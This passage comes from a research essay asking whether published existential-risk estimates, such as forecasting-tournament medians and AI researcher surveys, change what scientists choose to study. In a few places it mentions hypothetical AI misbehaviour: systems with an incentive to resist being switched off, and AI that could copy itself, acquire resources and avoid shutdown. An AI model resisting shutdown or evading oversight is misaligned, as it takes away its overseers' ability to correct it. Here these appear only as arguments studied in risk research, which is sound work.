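These results fit the view that costs and funding decide what researchers study, but Myers didn't test whether a belief about risk could lead researchers to change topics as money does. His $4 million figure is for moving between ordinary medical topics. Someone who believes that engineered viruses have a 3% chance of causing an existential catastrophe might move for much less, and nobody can tell from the NIH data how much less.

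### The pivot penalty

Scientists may demand so much money to change topics because they expect their work to suffer. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured the size of this effect using 37 million papers published between 1970 and 2020. They measured a pivot by how much the journals cited in a new paper differ from those its author cited in earlier work.

To apply it to one paper, count how often its reference list cites each journal, then do the same for everything the author published in the previous three years. Suppose Marta's recent papers cite a virology journal 40 times and a vaccine journal 30 times. Her new paper cites the same two journals 12 and 9 times, and a biosecurity journal 20 times. The similarity of the two lists is:

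(40 × 12 + 30 × 9) / (√(40² + 30²) × √(12² + 9² + 20²)) = 750 / (50 × 25) = 0.6

The pivot is 1 minus this value, or 0.4. It would be 0 if she had cited the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if she had cited only the biosecurity journal.

Hill and colleagues give three real examples, all from authors who published on COVID-19 in 2020.

| Earlier work | 2020 paper | Pivot |
|---|---|---|
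| Bat viruses and the MERS coronavirus | Isolating the new coronavirus | 0.18 |
| Immune responses to HIV and influenza | Whether a vaccine would match the variants in circulation | 0.51 |
| Statistical models of urban crime | Forecasting the spread of COVID-19 | 0.95 |

Papers that depart least from their authors' earlier work receive about 30% more citations than the average for their field and year, while those that depart most receive about 55% fewer. Nearly all the preprints that departed least were eventually published, compared with about two-thirds of those that departed most.

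Weaker scientists may pivot more, which would make pivoting look more harmful than it is. To check this, Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same author. Among papers from 2010, going from a pivot of 0 to a pivot of 1 lowered the chance of a hit (a paper in the top 5% for citations in its field and year) by 7.8 percentage points across all authors and by 5.3 points within the same author's work. Differences between scientists therefore explain about a third of the gap.

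Scientists might also move because their old topic has little left to discover, in which case the move would not be the cause of their weaker papers. To find people who had moved for a reason outside their control, Hill and colleagues studied authors who had cited a paper that a journal later retracted. After the retraction, those who had cited it more than once made pivots 0.037 larger than a comparison group did, and their chance of a hit fell by 0.7 percentage points. This is better evidence that moving itself does harm, but a retraction can also ruin a half-finished project, which would lower the chance of a hit even for an author who didn't move. Scaled up to a pivot of 1, the effect would be a loss of 19 percentage points, when only 5% of papers are hits in the first place, so other explanations like this are hard to dismiss.

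Citations matter to hiring committees, so the penalty gives an ambitious scientist a good reason to stay, but citations are a much worse measure of the good a scientist does. Suppose Marta's estimate of 240 lives assumed that she would be as productive in biosecurity as in influenza, and that lives saved fall in proportion to citations. The largest pivot would cut the 240 to about 83 (240 × 0.45/1.3), which is still more than the 50 she would save by staying. With these invented numbers, the penalty could lead her to stay in influenza for her career even though moving would save more people.

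The terms of a grant can matter as well as its size. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists funded by the NIH, whose renewal policies were harder on failure. The institute's scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and explored more novel lines of work. Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical researchers for *Why researchers change direction*, and many of those who had changed direction said that their funding had given them a protected space to do it. They also cited chance findings, failed experiments and new collaborators. The sample is too small to show how common each reason is, but few of the reasons involve comparing the sizes of the world's problems.

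The evidence so far suggests that AI tools do not make it easier for researchers to change fields, although they can explain an unfamiliar field in an afternoon. FQxI's *Risky Business* reports a January 2026 study of 41 million papers, in which scientists who used AI published over three times as many papers as those who did not, but the tools favoured established fields over new ideas. The study does not cover AI systems released since then.

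### The move to COVID-19

Many scientists changed topic within months in 2020. Hill and colleagues counted about 95,500 papers that year with COVID-19 in the title or abstract. Among scientists who had first published in 2005, more than 6,400 wrote at least one. Changing topic is therefore not always too difficult, since a researcher who had modelled urban crime went on to forecast an epidemic.

The pivot penalty still applied to research on COVID-19. The further researchers had moved from their earlier work to study it, the less prominent the journals that published them tended to be. Hill and colleagues judged the papers by their journals because papers from 2020 had not had long to collect citations. They measured a journal's prominence by the share of its earlier papers that had become hits.

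Governments and charities put a lot of money into COVID-19 research just as the danger appeared, so scientists' switch to the subject doesn't show that a large enough danger will move them by itself. A virologist who switched in April 2020 might have done so to save lives, to win one of the new grants, or because the university had closed its laboratories to other research. Several of the researchers Coburn interviewed mentioned that institutions had moved malaria researchers onto COVID-19, so some scientists had little choice.

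Hill and colleagues could not treat the pandemic as a natural experiment, because it affected all of science at once and left no unaffected group for comparison. Comparing countries that faced similar outbreaks but funded research at different times could bring us closer to an answer. If scientists moved before the money came, that would suggest the danger mattered apart from the funding. Even then, a scientist who wrote one COVID-19 paper and went back to crime statistics would count as having moved.

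The pandemic shows that scientists can move quickly, but it is weak evidence that a risk estimate would make them do so. They could see the hospitals filling up and did not need a probability to persuade them, whereas an engineered pandemic with a 3% chance of happening by 2100 has no patients yet.

### Cheaper ways to change direction

The barriers to changing topics that Myers and Hill measured affect people with established careers. A student choosing a thesis has no laboratory to re-equip and no reputation to lose. If one in twenty researchers in a field retired every year, and newcomers replaced them, newcomers would make up about 40% of the field after ten years (1 − 0.95^10). Estimates of existential risk could therefore change a field a great deal even if they influenced only students. This is one reason some research-priority organisations give thesis advice.

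Hill and colleagues included only authors with at least five papers, so they did not measure the penalty a typical student faces for changing topics. But they found that authors in the first three years after their first publication faced a penalty at least as large as those with ten or more years of publishing. The period when researchers can change topics with little penalty may therefore be short. Students also tend to choose from the projects their supervisors can fund, so past grants still influence what they study.

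An estimate can also change research without persuading any researchers. If an official at a funding agency believes the 3% figure and opens a call on engineered pandemics, Marta might apply for the money while still thinking the risk is 0.01%. NIH staff told Myers that targeted calls came partly from political pressure and partly from gaps in the agency's portfolio. Such gaps are close to what research-priority organisations mean by neglectedness. After the Zika outbreak of 2016 and 2017, Congress asked for research on the virus. The call for Zika vaccines that followed also covered many other pathogens, so the agency had not simply passed on the request. Nothing in this account suggests that anyone used an estimate of existential risk, but it does show how one could affect research.

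Funders can also pay for scientists to change fields. In 2019 Myers knew of no grant meant to let scientists change their laboratory's focus, but the Simons Foundation launched one, the Pivot Fellowship, in 2022. *The promises and perils of a mid-career pivot* (Physics Today, 2024) names a mentor in the new field and money to branch out as two keys to a successful switch. It also describes Alexie Leauthaud, who studied dark energy and dark matter. A wildfire forced her out of her home in 2020, and that experience, along with the scale of the migration that climate change could cause, led her to add work on adapting to a warmer world.

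In the Physics Today article *Changing your field of research is not as difficult*, a physicist who took up biology argues that changing fields is easy and that most scientists are wrong to fear it. The physicist found it hardest to win acceptance from referees in the new field. However, scientists who tried to switch and failed are less likely to write articles about it.

Many researchers could also work on a large risk while staying close to their current work. If Marta worked on faster ways to make vaccines, her pivot might be nearer to 0.18 than to 0.95, whereas moving to the regulation of DNA synthesis would mean starting almost from nothing. Machine-learning researchers can often take up AI safety with skills they already have, although those who decline give other reasons too. For people in this position, the difficulty of moving is a poor explanation for not moving, and a modest change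 in their beliefs about the risk could be enough to change their next project.

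## Does seeing an estimate change what people believe?

It is hard to say whether a published estimate changes researchers' beliefs even modestly, because no known randomised experiment has tested this on researchers. The closest evidence comes from forecasters, members of the public, a lecture audience and a group of Italian savers.

### Four months of argument

In the summer of 2021, Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock applied for a grant to ask a large group of people about threats to humanity and have them try to persuade one another. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the organisers, counts 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts.

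Karger described the four stages to 80,000 Hours. Participants first gave their forecasts in private. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage and wrote more than five million words.

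Forecasting tournaments usually reward accuracy once the outcome is known. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, partly because feedback comes so slowly. For dates after 2030, the organisers instead used "reciprocal scoring". Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the best predictors of the others' answers scored highest. This rewards people for knowing what others think, without requiring them to agree. The organisers also paid cash prizes to participants whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful.

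Participants in the tournament saw other people's estimates, had a financial reason to study them, and could earn money by changing minds. They saw arguments alongside the estimates, so the tournament can't separate the effect of the estimates from the effect of the arguments.

These are the median estimates for 2100 at the end. Extinction here includes any fall in the population to below 5,000.

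| Cause | Superforecasters: at least 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters: extinction | Experts in the subject: extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.5% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | – |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | – |
| Causes outside human control | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.004% |
| **Any cause** | **9.05%** | **1%** | **6%** |

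The experts also thought a global catastrophe was more likely than the superforecasters did, putting the chance at 12% from AI and 20% from all causes. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was more likely to cause extinction.

Participants did not debate engineered pathogens, the threat that would matter most to Marta. The project's funders worried that this might spread dangerous information, so the organisers asked about pathogens only in a separate survey afterwards. The superforecasters' 0.01% estimate covers only extinction, but it is a sixtieth of the 0.6% risk at which moving would save as many lives as staying.

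The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The largest shift Karger mentioned was on extinction from AI by 2100. The AI experts' median fell from 6% in the private first stage to 3% at the end. The superforecasters' median also fell, from 0.5% to 0.38%, which moved it slightly away from the experts'. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

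Karger put little weight on the change. It was statistically significant only if each forecast was treated as independent, and the forecasters had been talking to one another for months. News about growing interest in AI safety may also have reassured some of the experts. One reader of the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Unless the two medians cover the same people, some of the fall could have come from worried experts leaving.

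The two groups agreed much more about priorities. The organisers asked participants how they would divide the time of 100 new researchers among the threats, assuming the researchers could work effectively in many fields. Both groups gave the largest share to AI, but the exercise was hypothetical and did not require them to change their own work.

### Why so few people moved

The tournament participants' estimates did not converge, and *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) called this "the most puzzling scientific question" the project had raised. If two careful people put a risk at 6% and 0.5%, and each thinks the other is equally well informed, each should treat the other's estimate as evidence. If they simply split the difference, both would end up at about 3%.

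Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence that they were already right, and did so more when they were less likely to be embarrassed by a correction. Forecasters probably won't live to see whether their predictions for 2100 were right, for example. Consistent with this, the participants most convinced of the danger from AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

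The forecasts for different dates fit another explanation equally well. Karger pointed out that a flat line and an exponential curve look almost the same at the beginning, so someone who honestly expects the danger to rise steeply after 2040 would make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. The mistake about other people's views is better evidence for bias, but it concerns only the most worried participants and can't explain why the superforecasters held firm. Neither side could have won the argument by pointing to its record. The Forecasting Research Institute later found that the two groups have so far been about equally accurate on the questions with known answers.

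Some of the arguments also gave people little reason to change their minds. Karger recalled experts who said they had based their forecasts on Ord's book, and superforecasters who replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. The superforecasters had a point, since an estimate from a stranger is useful only if the stranger knows something you don't, and you can't tell that from the number alone.

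Several participants blamed the format. Replying to the announcement, one described a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and said feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another said they had changed their mind in many conversations but perhaps never in a comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

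The experts may also have been unusual. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so many had probably heard the main arguments before they signed up. Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. This suggests that their answers were influenced by a general sense of how fragile the world is, which would be hard to change with an argument about one technology.

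### Twenty-two people who disagreed

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive version with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed about AI. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two specialists. The concerned group had eleven specialists, recommended by other members of the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

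A group of sceptics and a group concerned about AI risk estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Argument probably caused only part of that five-point fall. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. People who give extreme answers also tend to give less extreme ones when asked again, even if they have learned nothing in between.

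Each group understood the other's arguments and could summarise them well. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in every field, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, whether killing every last person would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a cleverer species, arrived. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

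The 22 participants had video calls and understood one another's arguments, but they barely changed their views. This makes the tournament's format a less convincing explanation for what happened there. However, the sample was small, and the concerned group put in less than half as many hours as the sceptics.

The institute also asked participants to look for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift their beliefs a lot. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but Karger said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. If nobody had found such abilities by 2030, the concerned group would worry less. The institute still expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-point gap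 between the groups by only about 1.2 points.

Part of the reason is mathematical. The institute gives the example of a concerned person who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance that some event will happen by 2030. If it happens, the person's estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate will rise to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, has to equal what the person believes now:

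0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

Anyone who expects to become more sceptical on average should already be more sceptical. So people whose estimates differ by a factor of 200 are unlikely to find one question whose answer they both expect to bring their estimates closer together.

Both groups also thought they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. The institute's preferred explanation is that when people you trust change their minds, they have probably seen surprising new evidence. Some participants might also have been deferring to their friends. In either case, a respected virologist who began to worry about engineered pandemics could influence Marta more than the whole table of medians.

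One reader objected that failing to persuade superforecasters chosen for their scepticism is much weaker evidence than failing to persuade randomly chosen ones. That is correct, and it applies equally to the sceptics' failure to persuade the concerned group. One of the sceptics replied that long discussion could still have exposed gaps in their early thinking and raised their estimates by a few points, but it didn't.

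Some sceptics thought a low estimate was enough reason to take the problem seriously. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. The sceptics' median estimate for such a disaster was 1%, compared with 32% for the concerned group. Persuading people like this to raise their estimate from 1% to 3% might not change what they want done.

### What lay people think should come first

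*Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. The median American participant put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%. Participants wanted society to spend much more on preventing extinction, but thought the chance would have to be around 30% before prevention became the highest priority.

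If people would prioritize extinction risk only once it reached 30%, as they say, even Ord's estimate of one in six would not be enough. That threshold is odd if they are counting expected deaths, because a 5% chance of losing eight billion people means 400 million deaths on average. They may not do the multiplication, or they may think problems that are already killing people have a stronger claim. In either case, how likely they think extinction is has only a loose connection to how much priority they give it.

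Coleman and colleagues also tried to change people's minds by giving them reasons, but their judgements about the relative importance of preventing extinction hardly moved. This result concerns how people rank the problem, not how likely they think it is. It is also indirect evidence about how people would respond to a published estimate, because the study gave them reasons instead. None of the studies was specifically about researchers, who may be more used to weighing small probabilities.

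### The Harvard audience

A March 2026 event at Harvard seems to show that people can change their minds in about an hour. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. In his talk, Soares made a case rather than presenting a survey of estimates.

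*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports matched before-and-after answers from 89 people, who were already very worried when they arrived. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, and the share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority went from 93% to 96%. They were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their answers.

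The 20-point rise in the median overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

The newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. This fits with the tournament, where most participants had spent months or years on these questions. Marta knows a lot about viruses but has hardly thought about extinction, so she might respond more like the newcomers.

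It is unclear how much of the rise was real or would last. The roughly 180 people there had all chosen to come. Forty answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to skip the second, the matched group would make the event look more persuasive than it was. No control group heard a different talk. People who have just listened to a speaker argue for a high number may also feel they ought to give one, even anonymously. The paper is by Soares, who also co-wrote the book under discussion, and Kestin, who led the conversation. The figures could still be right, but someone with less at stake should repeat the study and survey the audience again some months later.

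### Two months later

A randomised study of another risk, *The impact of environmental risk information on beliefs and home insurance decisions*, shows why the delay matters. Burro, Castagnetti and colleagues (2026) surveyed 300 Italians with financial wealth of €50,000 to €500,000. They asked participants how many of 1,000 homes across Italy faced a medium to high risk from earthquakes, landslides, floods or coastal erosion, and offered €2.70 for an answer close to the experts' figure. Half the participants, chosen at random, then read official information, including that the true share is over 80%.

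This half guessed 319 homes on average before reading it and 475 afterwards. That is a 49% increase, but only about a third of the way to 800. They also raised their estimates of the risk to homes like their own.

Two months later, Burro and colleagues questioned 150 of the original 300 participants. Those who had read the information gave slightly lower estimates than those who hadn't, a difference well within chance. People's beliefs before the experiment predicted their answers better than whether they had read the information. With so few people, the comparison could have missed a lasting effect about half as large as the original one. Those who had changed their beliefs most were somewhat more likely to have asked for an insurance quote, at least after adjusting for other differences between people, but no more likely to have bought insurance.

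Some of the initial rise may not have been a change of belief. Only the people who had read the information answered the questions again that day, so a few may simply have moved their answers towards the figure they had been shown. Their estimate of how many Italian deaths were due to circulatory disease also rose by 14%, although the text didn't mention disease.

Burro's result is a warning about single exposures. A scientist who sees "one in six" in a headline is in much the same position as a homeowner who reads one paragraph. The result provides little evidence about people who hear the same estimate for years, such as a doctoral student who joins an AI safety group where colleagues mention such numbers every week.

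### Anchors and cascades

A person who has just seen a number tends to give an answer close to it, even if the number is irrelevant. Psychologists call this anchoring. Karger's team found a striking example when it surveyed several hundred members of the public alongside the tournament. Respondents gave a median estimate of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause.

The team then showed the same people the true probabilities of eight or ten other events, some of them very unlikely. The medians fell to one in 30 million for AI and one in 15 million overall. The AI median was 600,000 times lower than before, though nobody had told the participants anything new about AI. When the team later removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest remaining number. They may have believed all along that extinction was extremely unlikely, without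 having a particular figure in mind.

Giving people a comparison can also improve their estimates. During the 80,000 Hours interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she reasoned from it and changed her answer to one in 70,000, much closer to the correct answer of around one in 50,000. The chance of extinction has no known correct answer, so nobody can tell whether the public's estimate of 2% or its estimate of one in 30 million is closer to the truth.

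An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought experts and superforecasters might be harder to influence than the public, because most of the tournament's experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with odds. Another reader replied that an effect a thousand times weaker than the one on the public would still be enormous. By September 2024, the institute had not repeated the experiment with either group.

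Anchoring affects one person at a time, whereas an information cascade happens when people form their opinions in turn and each relies on those who went before, so many people can agree on the basis of very little evidence. Suppose a virologist publishes an estimate of 3% for an engineered pandemic. A second virologist would have said 0.2%, but averages that with the first estimate and publishes 1.6%. A third would also have said 0.2%, but averages that with the mean of the two published figures, 2.3%, and publishes 1.25%. A newcomer now finds three estimates with a median of 1.6%, though the median would have been 0.2% if all three virologists had worked alone.

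Although it is often sensible to take a colleague's opinion into account, the newcomer makes a mistake by counting the three figures as three independent judgements. Aird worried about this when he considered the 2020 proposal to show researchers Ord's estimates. He saw some value in adjusting one's beliefs to those of experts, but thought that researchers who could have worked out reasonable estimates of their own might copy the existing ones instead. Researchers would then appear to agree more, even though they knew less as a group.

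The tournament's private first stage guards against this by recording what people thought before they heard from anyone else. A survey of researchers who have been reading one another's work for ten years can't recover the opinions they started with.

### What a test on researchers would need

A good test would begin with virologists or machine-learning researchers who hadn't sought out a discussion of extinction. Inviting people to a general survey on risks from science would attract a more typical group than inviting them to a lecture on extinction. Each person would first privately estimate the chance of extinction from AI and the chance of one or two unrelated risks.

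The experimenters would then randomly assign people to see the experts' 3%, the superforecasters' 0.38%, or no estimate. Both figures are real, so the experimenters wouldn't have to invent one. They could also ask half of each group to answer in percentages and half in odds, to see how much the result depended on the format. Paying participants to predict one another's answers, as the tournament did, would reward effort without rewarding agreement with experts.

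Everyone, including those who saw no estimate, would answer again that day, after two months and after a year. It would be better to assign whole laboratories than individuals, because someone who had seen the 3% estimate might mention it to a colleague who was supposed to have seen nothing.

The study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups, it would need about 390 people in each to finish. If half dropped out, as half of the tournament's experts did, it would have to start with about 800 per group, or 2,400 across three groups. At the 14% response rate of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, that would take about 17,000 invitations, fewer than AI Impacts sent. Assigning whole laboratories to groups would raise the number of people needed, because people who work together tend to think alike.

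On the first day, people who saw 3% would probably give higher answers than people who saw 0.38%, but that could be just anchoring. If the difference were still there a year later, and their answers about the unrelated risks hadn't shifted in the same way, the estimate would most likely have changed what they believed.

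## Do researchers who think the risk is high change their work?

A researcher might come to believe a high estimate, still believe it a year later, and yet keep running the same experiments. The best evidence on whether talking about catastrophe changes researchers' work comes from the field of AI. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the dangers of advanced systems. About six months later, Gates asked them whether the conversation had changed anything.

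### Ninety-seven interviews

Gates picked 92 of the researchers from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and found the other five through informal recommendations. The 97 researchers had a median age of about 30, and 38 were doctoral students.

Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates asked whether and when AI would be able to do all current human jobs, then presented two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. As an example, Gates described an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Nobody knows how to turn wishes like these fully into mathematics that a machine can optimise. The second argument was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching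 them off.

The interviews covered two arguments and a discussion of them but included no table of risk estimates, so any changes they caused don't show how seeing a numerical estimate would have affected participants.

Of the 95 people who responded to the first argument, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 said both within an hour. Gates also asked some of them whether they would work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Of the 55 who answered, 13 (24%) were potentially interested. The share among all 97 was probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who had already rejected the arguments.

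Those who weren't interested mostly felt that the problem wasn't theirs to solve, because they had other priorities, skills and jobs. Some wanted to see examples of the danger in existing systems first, and others thought they were too far from the front of the field to help. Many interviewees assumed that AI companies, governments or society would deal with the problem. Even the 13 had reservations, and almost all of them said they would need to learn more, or need a specific research question or better incentives. They wanted projects close to what they already did, as we would expect given how hard it is to change topic.

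Hardly any of this is about how likely a catastrophe is. Eleven interviewees said that advanced AI was less dangerous than other large threats, and a risk estimate might have changed their minds. But someone who thinks the safety team at Google is dealing with the problem could raise their estimate from 1% to 5% and still believe that.

Five to six months later, Gates contacted 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15%, or about a dozen people, said it had caused them to take some new action at work.

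This would be a remarkable result for an hour's conversation, given that the Italian savers who read about risks to their homes had lost most of what they learned within two months. However, the researchers Gates interviewed were judging for themselves what the interview had caused and reporting it to Gates, so some may have said yes out of politeness. There was also no control group. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, a strikingly good image generator, in April 2022, and a researcher who was startled by it might have started reading about AI safety without ever meeting Gates. A "new action" could also be as small as raising the subject at a group meeting. And with only 82 replies, the true rate could easily be anywhere between about 9% and 24%.

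None of the dozen interviewees who took a new action had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. This may be chance rather than evidence that stated interest doesn't predict action. Only a little over half of all interviewees answered the question about interest, so perhaps seven of the dozen did. If interest had nothing to do with later action, the chance that all seven had said no would be about 15% (0.76^7). Interviewees may also have heard the question as an invitation to change careers, which they could decline and still take a smaller action.

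Gates found that researchers who accepted the arguments were no more likely to report a lasting effect or a new action than those who didn't. But none of the people who said the interview hadn't changed their mind about anything reported a new action afterwards. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense, because a researcher who had accepted the arguments for years would already have made whatever changes they were going to make.

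### What researchers want and what they do

Surveys reach many more people than interviews, but they mostly record stated priorities. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked 1,329 AI researchers how much society should prioritise research on minimising the risks of AI. Seventy percent said more than it does now, up from 49% in 2016. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated in *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) that such research made up only about 2% of AI articles between 2017 and 2022.

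It is tempting to conclude that most AI researchers don't act on their beliefs. But suppose all of the 70% wanted the share of safety research to double, from 2% to 4%. Only two in every hundred AI researchers would have to move, and the other 98 could stay where they were with a clear conscience. The survey question was about what society should do, and it left open who should do it. (The 2% is also only a rough guide to how many people worry about catastrophe. Someone who makes an image classifier harder to fool may count as a safety researcher without ever having thought about extinction.)

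Another question in the 2023 survey was more relevant to what researchers choose to work on. Participants read a summary of a concern raised by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". This is close to the first argument in Gates's interviews. 54% of participants called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But participants did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

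These answers are consistent, because a year of work on an important but very hard problem may produce little progress. Some researchers may also think it makes sense to wait until the dangerous systems exist. A higher estimate of the risk would not address either reason for not working on the problem now.

Researchers' views on the speed of AI progress are also weak evidence of what they work on, since someone who favours slower progress may still train larger models. Grace and colleagues asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make participants most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2023, 35% chose slower than the current speed and 39% chose faster. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Opinion may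 well have shifted, but the surveys asked different questions and may have covered different people.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Some worked for the companies most likely to automate it, so their concern may not have led them to change their work.

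### Three percent

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London invited nearly 100,000 researchers who had published AI papers to a survey that asked them to write down the one thing that worried them most about AI (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Of the 3,718 answers, 3% were about existential risk. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%) were more common.

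The 3% depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes spending a summer reading and coding them by hand, and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. Another 4% worried about alignment and control. Three smaller categories, for advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment, add up to 4.6%. If no answer fell into more than one of these five categories, about 12% of the researchers had concerns in this general area, which is four times the headline figure but still a small minority.

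In December of the same year, AI Impacts found that about half of the researchers it surveyed gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similarly bad. Given that, it seems strange that so few people named such an outcome as their main worry.

Some of the difference may come from who took part. O'Donovan and colleagues invited people who apply AI in other sciences and some social scientists who study it, and 7.6% responded. AI Impacts invited only people who had published at six leading venues. Portfolio reports that about 10% of them responded, and that staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less there.

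The questions probably matter more. AI Impacts asked directly about extinction, so everyone who answered had to think about it, while the London team asked an open question, which shows what was already on people's minds. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 10% over a future that may be centuries long, and worry much more about fake videos before the next election. O'Donovan and colleagues think the open question is better because asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. They may be right when the aim is to predict what people will work on, since a risk that researchers think of only when a survey mentions it is unlikely to be guiding their research.

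Belief in very powerful AI made only a small difference. Among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't think so.

### Whether sceptics just haven't read the arguments

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, two-thirds of them academics. Field took the survey's statements from the objections raised in 42 of Gates's interviews.

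Of the 111 respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Even someone who thinks researchers are already too concerned can easily agree that they should be concerned.

Field also asked participants how well they knew the ideas behind the worry. Sixty-three percent knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would share certain subgoals, such as staying switched on. Participants who knew the term better were less likely to say that the risks were overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

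That may be true, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. We would also see this correlation if people who were already worried went looking for things to read. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship in AI safety, where they would have learned the vocabulary and met many people who were worried.

Field's survey also included an experiment. Each participant read one of four texts, chosen at random, and rated the same statements before and after. Three of the texts, including an excerpt by Russell and part of an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, warned about dangerous technology. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. People who read the warnings became slightly more concerned, but the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

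Field's experiment is a rare randomised test of written arguments on AI researchers, but it was very small. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text. Comparing two groups of that size at the end would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, which is far larger than anyone should expect from a few minutes of reading. The experiment is therefore decent evidence against a dramatic change but almost no evidence against a modest one.

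### People who fear a risk choose to study it

Researchers who think the risk from AI is high and work on reducing it are easy to find. To conclude that their estimates changed their work, we need to know whether they held those estimates before they chose the work.
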